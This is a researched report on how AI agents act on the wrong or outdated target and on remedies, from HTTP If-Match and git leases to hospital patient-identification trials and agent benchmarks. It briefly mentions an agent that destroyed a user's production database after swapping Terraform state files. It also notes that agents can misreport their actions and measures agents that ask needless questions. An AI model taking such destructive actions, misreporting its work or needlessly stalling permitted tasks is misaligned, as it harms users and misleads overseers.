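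The user's words often show whether the agent should resolve a reference early, when it receives the request, or late, when it acts. "The latest launch document" and "whoever is on call" should be resolved late. If an agent checks at 17:55 who is on call and sends the alert at 18:05, the alert may go to someone whose shift has just ended. "This file" and "the John I wrote to this morning" should be resolved early, because a later search might find a newer file or a different John. "The launch document" could be meant either way, so if the versions differ in a way that matters, the agent should ask which one the user wants.

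In *Give Your AI Agent a Contacts Directory*, a guide from the email company Nylas, Barraclough recommends late resolution for mailing lists. The agent stores the group's ID and searches for its members at each send, so the next message includes any contacts added since the last one. The search returns at most 50 contacts by default, so larger groups need a higher limit.

Late resolution has its own risk, because the user approves a list that can still grow. If somebody adds a customer to the sales group after the approval, the customer gets the internal document too. The agent can keep the approved list, compare it with the new one, and ask again if the new one includes an outsider.

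### Changing a web record with If-Match

Operating systems have long had this problem with file names, which can come to refer to a different file between a check and the action that depends on it. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu et al., 2026) describes two standard remedies. A program can keep a direct reference to the file instead of its name, or it can combine the check and the action into one step so that nothing can change in between. Web services and developer tools have similar safeguards, which compare what the agent saw earlier with what is there now, so they can't detect a target that was wrong from the start.

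HTTP, the protocol behind the web, lets a server label each version of a record with an ETag. A client that wants to change the record can send the label back in a header called If-Match, and the server makes the change only if the label is still current. Suppose a user asks an agent to update a customer's phone number:

1. The agent reads the customer's record, which has the ETag "v17".
2. A colleague corrects the customer's street address, and the server stores the record as "v18".
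3. The agent sends back the whole record with the new phone number and `If-Match: "v17"`.
4. The server compares "v17" with "v18", changes nothing and returns error 412, "Precondition Failed".
5. The agent reads version 18, puts the new phone number into it and sends it with `If-Match: "v18"`.
6. The labels match, so the server stores version 19, which has both corrections.

Without the header, the server would have accepted the agent's first attempt and replaced the colleague's correction with the old street address. The HTTP specification edited by Fielding calls this the "lost update" problem.

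After a refusal, repeating the request with the old label will fail every time, as http.dev's *if match* points out. But if the agent sends its old copy with the new label, the request will succeed and erase the colleague's correction. A request without the If-Match header will do the same, unless the server requires the header, which it can do with error 428, according to *Conditional Requests*. If-Match also checks only the record being changed. If the agent cancels an order because a separate record shows it as unpaid, If-Match on the order won't detect that the customer has just paid.

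### Deleting by unique ID in Kubernetes

Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, lets people reuse the name of a deleted object. It also gives each object a unique ID (UID) that no other object in the cluster ever receives, according to Kubernetes' *Object Names and IDs*. Suppose an agent plans to delete a stuck job called "nightly-import", but a colleague deletes it first and starts a new one with the same name. If the agent then deletes by name, it will stop the new, working job.

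The agent can prevent this by including the UID it saw earlier as a precondition. If the UIDs differ, the server refuses the deletion with a "409 Conflict", according to Kubernetes' *delete options*. In a copy of the source code published by NetApp, the server checks the UID early and again when it carries out the deletion. According to the error message, somebody may have deleted and recreated the object.

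A matching UID doesn't show that the object is unchanged. If the colleague had repaired the original job instead of replacing it, the UID would still match and the agent would delete a working job. A precondition on the object's resource version would catch this, but routine status updates also change that version, so the server would refuse some deletions even when only the status had changed. Debian's *V1Preconditions* shows that both preconditions are optional, and an agent that deletes by name alone gets no protection from either.

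### Git's force-with-lease

Git normally refuses to overwrite a branch on the server if that would discard commits. The `--force` flag turns this check off. According to the Git manual, `--force-with-lease` overwrites the branch only if it is still at the commit the user expects. Git checks this at the time of the push.

Unless the command names the expected commit, git compares the server's branch with its local record of where that branch was at the last download, or fetch. Bjarmason (2017) warns in *push* that some editors fetch in the background, which makes this check unreliable. After a background fetch, the local record includes the colleague's new commits, so the comparison passes and the push discards work that the agent never looked at. Running `git fetch` just before the push as a precaution defeats the check in the same way.

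It's safer to note the commit when resolving the reference and name it in the command. Git ordinarily lets users delete a server branch without checking for new commits, but a lease works for deletions too:

`git push --force-with-lease=launch-old:a1c4e09 origin :launch-old`

If the branch was at commit a1c4e09 at 09:01, git would have refused this command at 13:00. Another flag, `--force-if-includes`, checks that the user's local branch has incorporated the fetched commits, but it has no effect when the command names the expected commit. Neither check protects a branch if the agent responds to the refusal by switching to `--force`.

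### Terraform's saved plans

Terraform can save a plan of changes and apply it later. The plan includes two values from the state file, which lists the resources Terraform manages. The lineage identifies a series of state files, and the serial number goes up with each new one in the series. Terraform applies the plan only if both values match those in the latest state file, according to a reply to kansberry in *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*.

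This could have helped Alexey Grigorev, whose agent replaced a new state file with an old one and then destroyed his production database. If, before the swap, he had saved a plan to delete only the duplicates, Terraform would presumably have refused to apply it afterwards, because the two files came from different series. A plan made after the swap would have passed the check, since it would have been based on the wrong file.

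The check compares state files, not the real servers and databases, so an old plan still passes if a colleague changes a server through the cloud provider's website. A new plan can reveal the change, as in *"terraform apply refresh-only" message after Upgrade from 0.15.1 to 1.0.11*, where Terraform reported that objects had "changed outside of Terraform". The check can also be too strict, because any new state file makes a plan stale, even if the difference is unrelated to the planned change. A forum answer in *Showing what has changed on stale plan* suggests making a new plan and comparing its text with the old one.

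### Re-reading a file before an edit

A coding agent may read a file, work on something else and then edit the file from memory. If the user has changed the file since the agent read it, writing out the whole file will erase those changes. An editing tool can prevent this by storing a hash (a short fingerprint) of the contents whenever the agent reads the file, then computing it again just before writing. If the hash has changed, the tool rejects the edit with an instruction to reread the file.

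A tool can instead require the agent to quote the passage it is replacing, and reject the edit if that passage is no longer in the file. This allows edits when somebody has changed an unrelated part of the file, but it doesn't detect changes elsewhere that affect the edit. For example, the passage may still call a function that the user has just renamed. The tool should also reject the edit if the passage appears more than once, since the quote doesn't identify which one to replace.

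Both methods leave a very short gap between the comparison and the write unless the tool also locks the file. Editing the file with a shell command leaves a larger gap because it bypasses the editing tool's checks.

### How often agents leave a gap

Computer scientists call these time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) errors. Research on them in language-model agents is recent and mostly focuses on attackers. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) found only two papers on the subject in its review, and both cover changes that also happen by accident.

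*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025), the earlier of the two papers, examined 66 tasks in banking, travel, chat and office work. It classed a task as exposed if the agent had to read something in one tool call and rely on it in a later one. Of the 66 tasks, 56 were exposed, meaning an error was possible, whether or not one occurred.

They tried three remedies with GPT-4o. Rewriting the user's request to discourage such gaps reduced the number of exposed plans only from 55 to 53. A monitor that looked for risky pairs of tool calls detected 14% of the exposed sequences that the agent planned. Fusing two calls into one worked better, cutting the average gap in the chat tasks from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. But the model can't reason between fused calls. A fused "find John and email him" tool would have to choose a John without showing the agent the candidates.

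With all three remedies, the share of runs containing a gap fell from 12% to 8%, a difference of about three tasks. The 12% is hard to reconcile with 55 exposed plans out of 66. It may cover only the runs the monitor flagged, since 14% of 55 is about eight runs, or 12% of 66.

### When the screen changes before the click

Agents that operate screens are more exposed to stale references, because a web page has no equivalent of If-Match. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) explains that the check happens when the model reads a screenshot, and the use happens when the agent clicks the mouse. The model may spend several seconds thinking between the two.

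Jiang and colleagues write Bind(a, s) for the element or value that an action a refers to when the page is in state s. If s_c is the page at the check and s_u is the page at the use, an error occurs when

s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u).

A new advert at the foot of the page does no harm because it satisfies only the first condition, but one that covers the button satisfies both.

One study tested ten open-source agents on nine custom-built pages and five real websites. Seven agents clicked the wrong element when the layout shifted. The other three selected elements by their identifiers instead of their screen positions, so their clicks still reached the right element. But identifiers don't help when an element stays in place and its meaning changes. In one test, the user wanted a ticket for no more than $600, and the price rose from $500 to $700 while the agent was thinking. All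 ten agents failed when values changed or codes expired.

The researchers then tried two remedies on one of the agents, running each case ten times. Warning the agent in the prompt that pages can change made no difference. The other remedy monitored the page while the agent was thinking and cancelled the action if anything changed. This reduced the share of cases with an error from 100% to 0% and added less than 0.05 seconds per step, but left a gap of about 0.13 seconds between the final check and the click.

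The remedy stops the agent and alerts the user, so the 0% doesn't mean that the agent completed the tasks. The researchers acknowledge that the remedy may stop the agent unnecessarily on any page with rotating adverts. A developer could reduce these false alarms by checking only the element the agent is about to use and the facts that matter to the request, such as the price.

Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, studied what an agent should do after it notices a change. They ran the same tasks under three conditions. In the first, the screen stayed still until the agent acted. In the second, the agent saw the screen change, but the task still accepted an answer that had been right at the start. In the third, the answer had to be right when it arrived. When the task was to click a moving balloon, Qwen3.8-27B succeeded every time in the first two conditions and never in the third,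 where it chose correctly and met the deadline but the balloon had moved by the time it clicked.

They then compared keeping the original action, running the model again on a new screenshot, and updating only the position or code in the pending action. These are the successes out of 100 trials with the same model:

| What changed | Kept the action | Ran the model again | Updated the action |
|---|---|---|---|
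| A balloon moved slowly (2 pixels a second) | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| A balloon moved faster (4 pixels a second) | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| A balloon jumped once and stopped | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| A login code changed once | 0 | 98 | 100 |
| A named balloon moved among others | 0 | 0 | 99 |

Running the model again took up to 6.1 seconds longer, so it helped only when the screen had stopped changing. With the slow balloon, it turned a success into a failure. Updating the action took about a thousandth of a second. Another model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, succeeded in 69 trials with updates and none without them when the balloon moved at 8 pixels a second. However, the researchers had to write a separate update method for each kind of task. The tasks are also artificial, and targets in office software rarely move as the balloon does.

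An automatic update is safe when the agent follows the same resource to a new place, but not when the change affects whether the user would still want the action. An agent may follow a "Buy" button that has moved down the page, but it shouldn't accept a new price on the user's behalf. In one of Chen and Wang's tasks, a trading signal reversed while the model was processing. Updating the click couldn't help because the agent needed to make a new decision.

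### References lost in a summary

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a long task exceeds the limit, the host often replaces the older messages with a summary, which can omit details the agent needs to identify a target.

In the launch example, a summary made at noon might read, "The user wants the launch document sent to sales once the tests pass." This leaves out the file's ID, the version and the words "I just showed you". The agent then has to search for "the launch document" again and will probably find version 5. The summary has turned an early reference into a late one. A summary could also do the reverse by replacing "everyone in the sales group" with a list of 12 addresses.

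A summary can also omit the user's answers. If the user explained at 09:02 that "John" meant Marsh, and the summary includes only "send a copy to John", the name is ambiguous again. If the summary also includes the fact that the user clarified the recipient, the agent might not ask again.

The host can avoid this by keeping a record of resolved references outside the conversation and giving it to the model after each summary. For the launch task, the record would look like this:

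| User's words | Stored identifier | When to resolve | Check before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The document I just showed you" | File ID, version 4 | Early | Attach version 4 |
| "The old launch branch" | `launch-old` at commit a1c4e09 | Early | Stop if the branch has moved |
| "Everyone in the sales group" | The group's ID and the approved list | Late | Ask if there are new outsiders |

The tools should take identifiers directly from this record so that the model never has to retype them. Keeping the user's own words lets the agent or the user check the resolution later.

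### Approvals given hours earlier

An approval becomes less reliable as time passes. Suppose a resource changes once every eight hours on average, at random times. The chance that it has changed t hours after the approval is

1 − e^(−t/8).

The chance that the resource has changed is about 1% after five minutes and 39% after four hours. If a task depends on three such resources that change independently, the chance that at least one has changed after four hours is 78%.

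It's better to store the resource's version with the approval and compare it with the current version when the agent acts. Making every approval expire after an hour would be too strict for an archive that nobody touches and too lax for a busy branch. Time limits are still useful for resources without versions, such as phone numbers and many web pages.

If something has changed, the host needs to stop only the action that the change affects. At 13:00 the agent could still send version 4 of the document, since that is what the user approved. It could send the document to Omar instead of Priya, because the user had asked for the whole sales group. But it should leave the branch alone and tell the user that a colleague has added two commits since 09:05. If the user is still in a meeting, waiting does little harm, because the agent can delete the branch later.

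Some actions can't be delayed, such as buying a ticket before it sells out. For these, the user can approve a condition in advance, for example any seat on a particular flight for up to £600. The approval then remains valid as the price changes, provided the seller's system checks the limit in the same step as the purchase.

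## What hospitals learned about acting on the wrong patient

Competent doctors and nurses sometimes give a patient treatment meant for someone else, and hospitals have tested remedies in studies covering millions of orders. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* (Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) describes serious cases. In one, surgeons removed a healthy kidney from a man who had the same name as a patient due for that operation. In another, staff didn't try to restart a patient's heart because they had opened someone else's record, which contained a "do not resuscitate" order.

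### Why a room number doesn't identify a patient

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, requires staff to use at least two identifiers when they provide care. The rule now appears in its *National Performance Goals* (2025), which took effect in January 2026 and replaced an older set of goals without adding requirements, according to Stanton (2025). The document gives a medical record number and a telephone number as examples of identifiers. The Commission's *National Patient Safety Goals* for outpatient clinics also accept a name, and explain that the rule is meant to establish that this is the person the treatment is for, and then to match the treatment to that person.

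If a hospital has two patients called John Smith, a nurse who checks only the name can't tell them apart. If patients' birth dates fall evenly across 80 years, the chance that the two men share one is about 1 in 29,000, so checking the birth date as well will almost always distinguish them. Newborn twins share a surname and a birthday and may not have first names yet, so hospitals have to use a different method to identify newborns.

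The rules don't allow a room number or any other location as an identifier, because the patient in that location can change. If a nurse prepares a drug at 09:00 for "the patient in room 12" and somebody else has that room by 11:00, the number has become a stale reference that still leads to a real patient. Checking the door number again would confirm only that the nurse has found room 12. An agent takes the same risk when it stores a contact as "the second one in the list".

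Staff also have to label blood and other samples in the patient's presence. A nurse who labels six tubes at a desk afterwards has to remember whose blood is in each, and nobody can spot a mistake just by looking at the label.

### Three checks before surgery

A surgeon can have the right patient and still cut into the wrong knee. The Universal Protocol, the Joint Commission's procedure for preventing this, has three parts:

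1. **Verification.** Before the procedure, staff check that they have the right patient, procedure and site, with the patient's help when possible. They use a standard list to make sure that they have the signed consent form, labelled scans and any implants or blood they need.
2. **Site marking.** If the procedure could take place at more than one site, a practitioner who is accountable for it and will be present marks the correct one. The mark has to remain visible after the team has cleaned and covered the skin, and a sticker alone isn't enough. Hospitals need a written alternative for cases such as teeth and premature infants, whose skin the mark might tattoo.
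3. **Time-out.** Immediately before the first incision, the whole team stops and agrees on at least the patient's identity, the site and the procedure. If a different surgeon takes over for a second procedure on the same patient, the team does this again.

The consent form, the patient and the team members can each contradict the others, so an error in one may be noticed. The surgical mark also stays on the patient's body, whereas a detail in an agent's notes can be lost when the host summarizes the conversation.

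Hospitals and other providers reported 127 wrong surgeries to the Joint Commission in 2024, 13% more than the year before, according to *Patient falls, wrong surgeries, care delays lead rise in sentinel events* (Danford, 2025). About half caused severe temporary harm and 36% caused permanent harm, though nobody died. Of the 127 operations, 68% (about 86) were at the wrong site, 12% (about 15) were on the wrong patient, 11% were the wrong procedure and 9% used the wrong implant, according to *Make All Surgeries the Right Ones*, from AORN, an American association of operating-room nurses. In more than half of the wrong-site cases, somebody had confused left and right.

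These numbers can't show how common the errors are. Most reporting is voluntary and covers only a small proportion of actual events, according to the Joint Commission's *Sentinel Event Data Summary*. Organisations reported 96% of the 1,411 events of 2023 themselves, according to its *Now available*. The 13% rise could therefore reflect more errors or more willingness to report them. Becker's Hospital Review's *Top 10 Sentinel Events Reviewed in First Half of 2013* (2013) lists 60 operations involving the wrong patient, site or procedure in those six months. That is close to the 2024 rate, but voluntary reports can't show whether the true rate has changed.

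The reports show that surgical teams operate on the wrong site even where the rules require three checks. They don't show how often teams skipped the time-out or went through it without thinking, though both are plausible. Weatherford and colleagues write that staff sometimes skip identity checks in ordinary care. A time-out in which everyone says "yes" to whatever the surgeon announces adds very little. Nerve blocks and pain injections made up a third of the left-right errors. These procedures are often short and repetitive, so a check could easily become a habit, but it's impossible to say whether they carry a higher risk without knowing how many were done correctly.

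### How researchers count near misses

Voluntary reports capture too few errors to test a remedy, so researchers search the logs of electronic ordering systems for a pattern called retract-and-reorder. Suppose a doctor orders an antibiotic for John Smith at 10:00, cancels it at 10:03 and orders it for Joan Smith at 10:04. The doctor probably opened the wrong record and then noticed the mistake.

Under the rule, an event counts when a clinician cancels an order within ten minutes of placing it and then, within the next ten minutes, places it for a different patient. *Preventing Wrong-Drug and Wrong-Patient Errors with Indication Alerts in CPOE Systems* (Lambert, 2022) adds that an event doesn't count if the first patient gets the same order again within 24 hours.

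In *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013) checked the measure against clinicians' own accounts. Of 223 events that fitted the pattern, 170 were real wrong-patient orders, or 76.2% (95% confidence interval 70.6% to 81.9%). They estimated that clinicians at four hospitals had placed 5,246 orders for the wrong patient in 2009. According to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, that is 58 in every 100,000 orders, while voluntary reports had suggested about nine a year for an average hospital. The comparison is slightly misleading, since people have less reason to report a mistake they fixed in three minutes. Lambert notes that the researchers rated 166 of the mistakes life-threatening.

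Interviews held soon after the errors also showed that interruptions were the main cause. A doctor would open a second patient's record to deal with a question, then place the first patient's order there. *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) reports that interruptions explained 80.6% of the errors. Clicking on the name next to the intended one, which focus groups and surveys had suggested as the cause, explained only 10.6%.

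The measure has two weaknesses. About a quarter of the events are false alarms, for example when a doctor cancels a duplicate order and happens to order the same thing for the next patient. A remedy can't prevent false alarms, so they make it look less effective than it is. The measure also counts only the errors that clinicians noticed, and the errors that harm patients are mostly unnoticed. Spector and colleagues argue that noticed and unnoticed errors have the same causes, so a remedy for one should work for the other. That is reasonable for a remedy that acts before the order, but a change that made clinicians less likely to notice their mistakes would also lower the count and look like a success.

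### Clicking a button and entering the details again

Adelman and colleagues then used the measure in a randomised trial of 4,028 clinicians and 901,776 ordering sessions, which ran from December 2010 to June 2011. The trial compared two ways of checking the patient's identity with a control group that had neither. One group saw an alert with the patient's name, gender and age when they opened the order screen, and had to click once to confirm the patient. Another group had to enter the patient's initials, gender and age before they could reach the order screen.

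The alert reduced the odds of a near miss by 16% (odds ratio 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.72 to 0.98). Re-entry reduced them by 40% (0.60, 0.50 to 0.71). If false alarms made up the same share as in the validation and neither remedy affected them, the real reductions were about 21% for the alert and 52% for re-entry.

Both screens showed the same kind of information, so the difference probably comes from what the clinician had to do with it. A clinician can click a button without reading the name above it, but entering initials and an age requires recalling the intended patient or reading the details on the screen. A clinician who recalls John Smith, aged 71, while a 34-year-old's record is open will enter details that don't match. But re-entry still left about half of the near misses, perhaps because some clinicians copied the details without thinking about whose they were.

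Re-entry also takes time. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) reports 6.6 seconds for the 2013 trial and, for its own eight-week pilot, 6.2 seconds at first and 4.0 seconds later. Near misses fell by 35% in the pilot.

Five emergency departments in New York City used a system that made clinicians wait at least 2.5 seconds before they could confirm the patient's identity. Wrong-patient orders fell from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000, according to NEJM Journal Watch, but preventing each error took an hour and a half of doctors' time. The wait took up about two minutes of each doctor's shift, which seems worthwhile to prevent a fatal drug order but not a duplicate blood test.

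The staff time needed to avert each near miss depends on how common errors are. In a later trial at a large New York health system, about 88 in every 100,000 ordering sessions contained a near miss. At that rate, if re-entry took 6.6 seconds each time and reduced near misses by 40%, averting one would take about five hours of staff time. The emergency departments spent less time per near miss averted, mainly because they had more errors to prevent. A hospital or developer gets more benefit for the time spent by using the check only where mistakes are frequent or severe.

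### Two remedies that didn't reduce near misses

If doctors return to the wrong record after an interruption, a possible remedy is to let them open only one record at a time. American guidance recommended this limit in 2016, based on expert opinion.

*Effect of Restriction of the Number of Concurrently Open Records* (Adelman, Applebaum and colleagues, 2019) tested whether limiting clinicians to one open patient record reduces wrong-patient orders. The researchers randomly assigned 3,356 clinicians to a limit of one or four open records and followed them through 12.1 million orders between October 2015 and April 2017. Near misses occurred in 90.7 of every 100,000 sessions with a limit of one and 88.0 with a limit of four, a difference that could easily be chance (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.90 to 1.20). The researchers also found no difference when they looked separately at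 emergency departments, wards and outpatient clinics.

The trial had less power than its size suggests, because clinicians who could open four records completed 66% of their sessions with only one open. The limit could not have affected those sessions, so a moderate benefit in the others might not show up in the total. But Weatherford and colleagues report that some clinicians got around the limit by using a colleague's login or giving orders aloud, and their revised national guide no longer recommends one. The limit may have done so little because a doctor with only one record open can still have the wrong one open.

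Lambert led a study of a less direct approach. If a doctor ordered a drug and the patient's record listed no condition that would explain it, the system prompted the doctor for the reason. A doctor ordering insulin in the wrong record might then notice that this patient doesn't have diabetes. The alerts improved the records, because doctors added many missing conditions, but wrong-patient retract-and-reorder events didn't change significantly.

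The researchers also counted orders that a doctor started for one patient, abandoned before signing and then placed for another. These rose from 156 to 276 per 100,000. The researchers had hoped for a rise, since each such event can be a mistake that a doctor caught even earlier. But the number would also rise if doctors started more orders in the wrong record. A before-and-after comparison can't rule this out, and the pandemic disrupted the hospitals in New York during the study.

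### Photographs on the order screen

A photograph of the patient gives the doctor another chance to notice a mistake without adding a step. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* (Salmasian, Blanchfield and colleagues, 2020) covered 2.56 million orders for 71,851 patients. The odds of a near miss were 28% lower when the patient's photograph appeared at the top of the screen (odds ratio 0.72, 95% confidence interval 0.57 to 0.89). *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events* (Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues, 2024) found 40% lower odds in a children's hospital system.

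Neither study assigned photographs at random. Emergency staff in the first study encouraged patients to have their pictures taken, but may have had less time to do so with the sickest patients, whose doctors were also under the most pressure. That could make photographs look more effective than they are.

A newer randomised trial avoids this problem. According to the registry entry copied by Syfrah (2018), its first participants enrolled in November 2021 at three American medical centres, and its results were posted in March 2025. Clinicians using one ordering system saw no photograph, a photograph at the top of the screen, a photograph in a pop-up that they had to click, or both. All three displays significantly reduced wrong-patient orders, according to *Displaying Patient Photos in Medical Records Reduces Errors, Improves Patient Safety*, from AHRQ, the American health agency that supports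 research on patient safety. The pop-up worked no better than the photograph at the top of the screen, and using both added no significant benefit.

AHRQ's account gives no effect sizes, so it doesn't show whether photographs prevent 28% of near misses or far fewer. The trial does suggest that a hospital with photographs has little reason to add the pop-up, which would take clinicians' time and add to approval fatigue. Photographs also take work. Only about 40% of patients had one when the project began, and staff spent three months raising that share.

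A photograph may work well because the doctor doesn't have to read it. Photographs of John Smith, a man of 71, and Joan Smith, a woman of 34, are easy to tell apart even though the names look alike on a screen. A photograph would help much less with newborn twins.

### Distinctive names for newborns

Babies often need treatment before their parents have named them. Many hospitals used to register them as "Babygirl" or "Babyboy" with a surname, so a doctor in an intensive care unit might see Babygirl Jackson, Babygirl Johnson and Babygirl Jones one after the other. Spector and colleagues note that near misses were more common in these units than in general children's wards.

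One 50-bed unit began including the mother's first name in each newborn's name, as in Wendysgirl Jackson, Brendagirl Johnson and Catherinesgirl Jones. Twins also got a number, such as 1Wendysgirl and 2Wendysgirl. The odds of a near miss fell by 36%, according to Columbia University. This was a before-and-after study in a single unit, so other changes may have contributed. The Joint Commission has required distinct names for newborns since January 2019, and Epic, a company that makes hospital record systems, adopted the new names as its standard.

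The change makes babies' names more distinct at registration, before any doctor opens a record, so busy staff don't have to remember an extra step. But it can also make a baby's name more like the mother's. Wendysgirl Jackson is easier to tell from Babygirl Johnson but harder to tell from her mother, Wendy Jackson. Weatherford and colleagues describe a doctor who ordered psychiatric drugs for a newborn after mistaking him for his mother because he was listed as "MC Jane Doe", where MC stood for "male child". Twins' names also still differ by only a single digit, which a tired person can overlook.

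### When a second check adds nothing

Hospitals increasingly put a barcode on each patient's wristband for a nurse to scan before giving care. In one analysis cited by Weatherford and colleagues, facilities with electronic identification had less than a third as many samples containing the wrong patient's blood as those that checked by hand. Some nurses kept a copy of the wristband away from the bed and scanned that instead, so the system recorded a correct match although nobody had checked the person in the bed.

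The copied barcode was genuine and matched the order. But both came from the hospital's records, so the match could only show that those records were consistent. The scan is useful when one of the two identifiers comes from the patient's body. A palm scan is harder to bypass with a copy because the patient has to be present.

Suppose each of two checks misses a wrong target 10% of the time. Let p be that chance and ρ the correlation between the two checks' misses. The chance that both miss the error is

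p² + ρp(1 − p).

If the checks are independent, ρ is 0 and both miss 1% of errors. If they always fail together, ρ is 1 and both miss 10%, so the second check catches nothing that the first missed. At ρ = 0.5, both miss 5.5%, more than five times as many as with independent checks.

An agent can easily run a second check that misses every mistake the first one missed. If it has chosen John Abara's address for a contract meant for John Marsh and looks the address up again, the name and address will match, as they would in a bank's payee check, because both come from the same entry. If it also looks up Abara's telephone number and employer, it will have four matching identifiers but no new evidence about whom the user meant. The two-identifier rule wouldn't catch the mistake either if the agent took both identifiers from Abara's entry.

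A second source is useful only if it could contradict the first. For example, the contract might name Marsh as the person who has to sign it, or the user might have called him "John in finance" earlier. The server can also do the comparison, as in the street check. A second language model that reads the same conversation and lookup result is a weaker check, because whatever misled the first model can mislead it too. It may still catch a slip, such as an address the first model copied incorrectly.

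### What carries over to agents

Hospital staff and agents fail in different ways, so some remedies transfer to agents better than others. None of the trials involved software agents, so the last column below is a judgement.

| Hospital practice | Version for an agent | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Two identifiers | Compare two details of the target with what the user said | Yes, if they don't both come from the agent's own choice |
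| No room numbers | Don't identify a resource by its position in a list or on a screen | Yes |
| Site marking | The user tags the branches to delete, and the tool refuses any others | Yes, if the agent can't add tags |
| Time-out | Check the target again just before acting | Partly, because it needs a person or a separate system |
| Entering details again | Type the name of the target | Only if the user types it |
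| Photographs | Show the user a contact's photograph and organisation | Probably, for the user |
| Distinctive names | Give databases, branches and contacts names that differ clearly | Yes |
| One open record | Let the agent open one customer's record at a time | The trial gives no reason to expect a benefit |

Re-entering the patient's details would work poorly as a check on the agent itself, although it had the best result of the hospital remedies whose effect was measured in a published randomised trial. It helps a person who has the right patient in mind but the wrong record open. An agent would enter the details of whichever target it had chosen, as it would when a tool requires a name before a deletion.

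An agent that handles several customers in one conversation may use an identifier left over from an earlier request, much as an interrupted doctor may place an order in the last record opened. The comparison is inexact because a question from a nurse doesn't make an agent lose its place. The 2019 trial is a poor guide to whether separating the customers would help. Its limit on doctors still let them open any record, whereas a developer could start a new session for each customer with access only to that customer's account.

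Distinctive names are the most promising practice to copy, because both people and models read them. A company could name its databases "bookings-production" and "bookings-test" instead of calling both "main" in separate cloud accounts, and an address book could show "John Marsh (Finance)" instead of "John". The 36% figure from the newborns is too uncertain to predict the benefit for software. The mother-and-baby confusion shows that a developer should compare a new name with every other name the agent might see beside it. After a database is renamed, a script or a colleague may still use "main", and the agent then has to work out which database that name refers to.

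## Testing for wrong-target actions and catching them in use

Hospitals can count near misses among millions of orders, but the developer of a new agent has to look for wrong-target errors before anyone relies on it. Most names in an address book belong to only one person, so ordinary test requests will reveal few of these errors. The developer therefore has to write test requests with names that match more than one target.

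### A test in matched versions

Suppose an agent's work includes sending contracts. The developer writes one request, "Send the supply contract to John", and runs it with different records.

| Version | What the agent can find | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| One match | John Marsh | Send the contract without asking |
| Two matches | John Marsh and John Abara, with nothing to show which is meant | Ask, then send it to the John the user names |
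| Two matches and a clue | Both Johns, and a contract that names Marsh as the signatory | Send it to Marsh without asking |

The first two versions are both essential, because an agent that always sends will pass the first and fail the second, while one that always asks will do the reverse. The third version catches agents that ask even when the answer is available to them, as Babu and Indukuri's gate often did.

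The rest of the procedure has five steps.

1. Shuffle the records and give them new identifiers in each run. Otherwise, an agent that always picks the first result will look good or bad depending on where the developer put Marsh. In the retail test by Zhao and colleagues, agents using the released lookup changed the wrong account only when the namesake came first.
2. Run each version with the lookup the agent will really use, and again with one that lists every match. If the agent fails only with the real lookup, the developer should fix the lookup first.
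3. Simulate a user who knows which John they mean but says so only if asked. In 59 of the 87 retail tasks, the original customer's instructions gave only a name and zip code, so no question could have separated the two accounts. A few runs should include a user like that, and the agent should then leave both accounts alone.
4. Score each run from the tool log, by comparing the identifier in the call with the intended target's. The agent's final message is weaker evidence because an agent can misreport what it did.
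5. Repeat each version several times, since an agent may ask in one run and guess in the next.

### What each measure leaves out

A single measure can make a bad agent look good.

| Measure | Share of runs in which the agent | Who can score well on it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong-target rate | Acted on a resource the user didn't mean | An agent that never acts |
| Completion | Did what the user asked to the intended target | An agent that reads out a stranger's details along the way |
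| Unnecessary questions | Asked although the available information settled the target | An agent that always guesses |
| Disclosure | Revealed another person's data | An agent that changes the wrong account without saying much |
| Clean runs | Completed the task with no wrong target, disclosure or unnecessary question | An agent that does well on easy tasks, if the test has few collisions |

The unnecessary-question rate should cover only runs in which no question was needed, including those with a clue. Babu and Indukuri left out the runs with a clue, which is how their gate scored zero.

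Zhao and colleagues count a retail conversation as clean if the agent completed the task without changing the wrong account or leaking the namesake's data. They don't count unnecessary questions. With the original customers, switching from the released lookup to the complete one improved all the separate measures but not the share of clean conversations:

| Lookup | Wrong account | Leaked data | Completed | Clean |
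|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 11.6% | 46.4% | 38.4% | 34.9% |
| Complete | 5.1% | 39.3% | 49.5% | 33.9% |

Agents completed more tasks with the complete lookup, but they often leaked data. The difference in clean conversations is small and could be due to chance. The result also depends on what counts as a leak. The masked lookup had a clean rate of 60.7% with customers who knew their street, but agents using it often mentioned the namesake's street, which the researchers counted separately.

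Combining the measures into one score can hide the worst errors. Babu and Indukuri report "safe success", the share of runs in which an agent completed a task it could resolve or deferred on one it couldn't. Agents that had to act directly scored 74.0% and those with the gate scored 40.0%, although only those with the gate avoided wrong targets. An unnecessary question lowers the score as much as deleting the wrong file. A developer should report the measures side by side and set a separate limit for wrong targets.

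### AgentAbstain

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) tests whether agents know when not to act. The benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated software environments. The agent should act in one task of each pair. In the other, the researchers changed the request, the data or the tools so that the agent should refuse or ask. For example, a request to send a patient's record might not say which patient, or a user might mention a 2 pm meeting that the calendar lists at 3 pm. Some pairs involve other problems, such as a broken tool.

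Language models generated the tasks and environments. Three people checked a sample of 100 pairs, and each rated between 94% and 98% of them as well designed.

An agent passes a pair only if it gets both tasks right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The 17 models scored between 33.0% and 59.5%. The table shows three of them and the average.

| Model | Acted when it should | Held back when it should | Both right |
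|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
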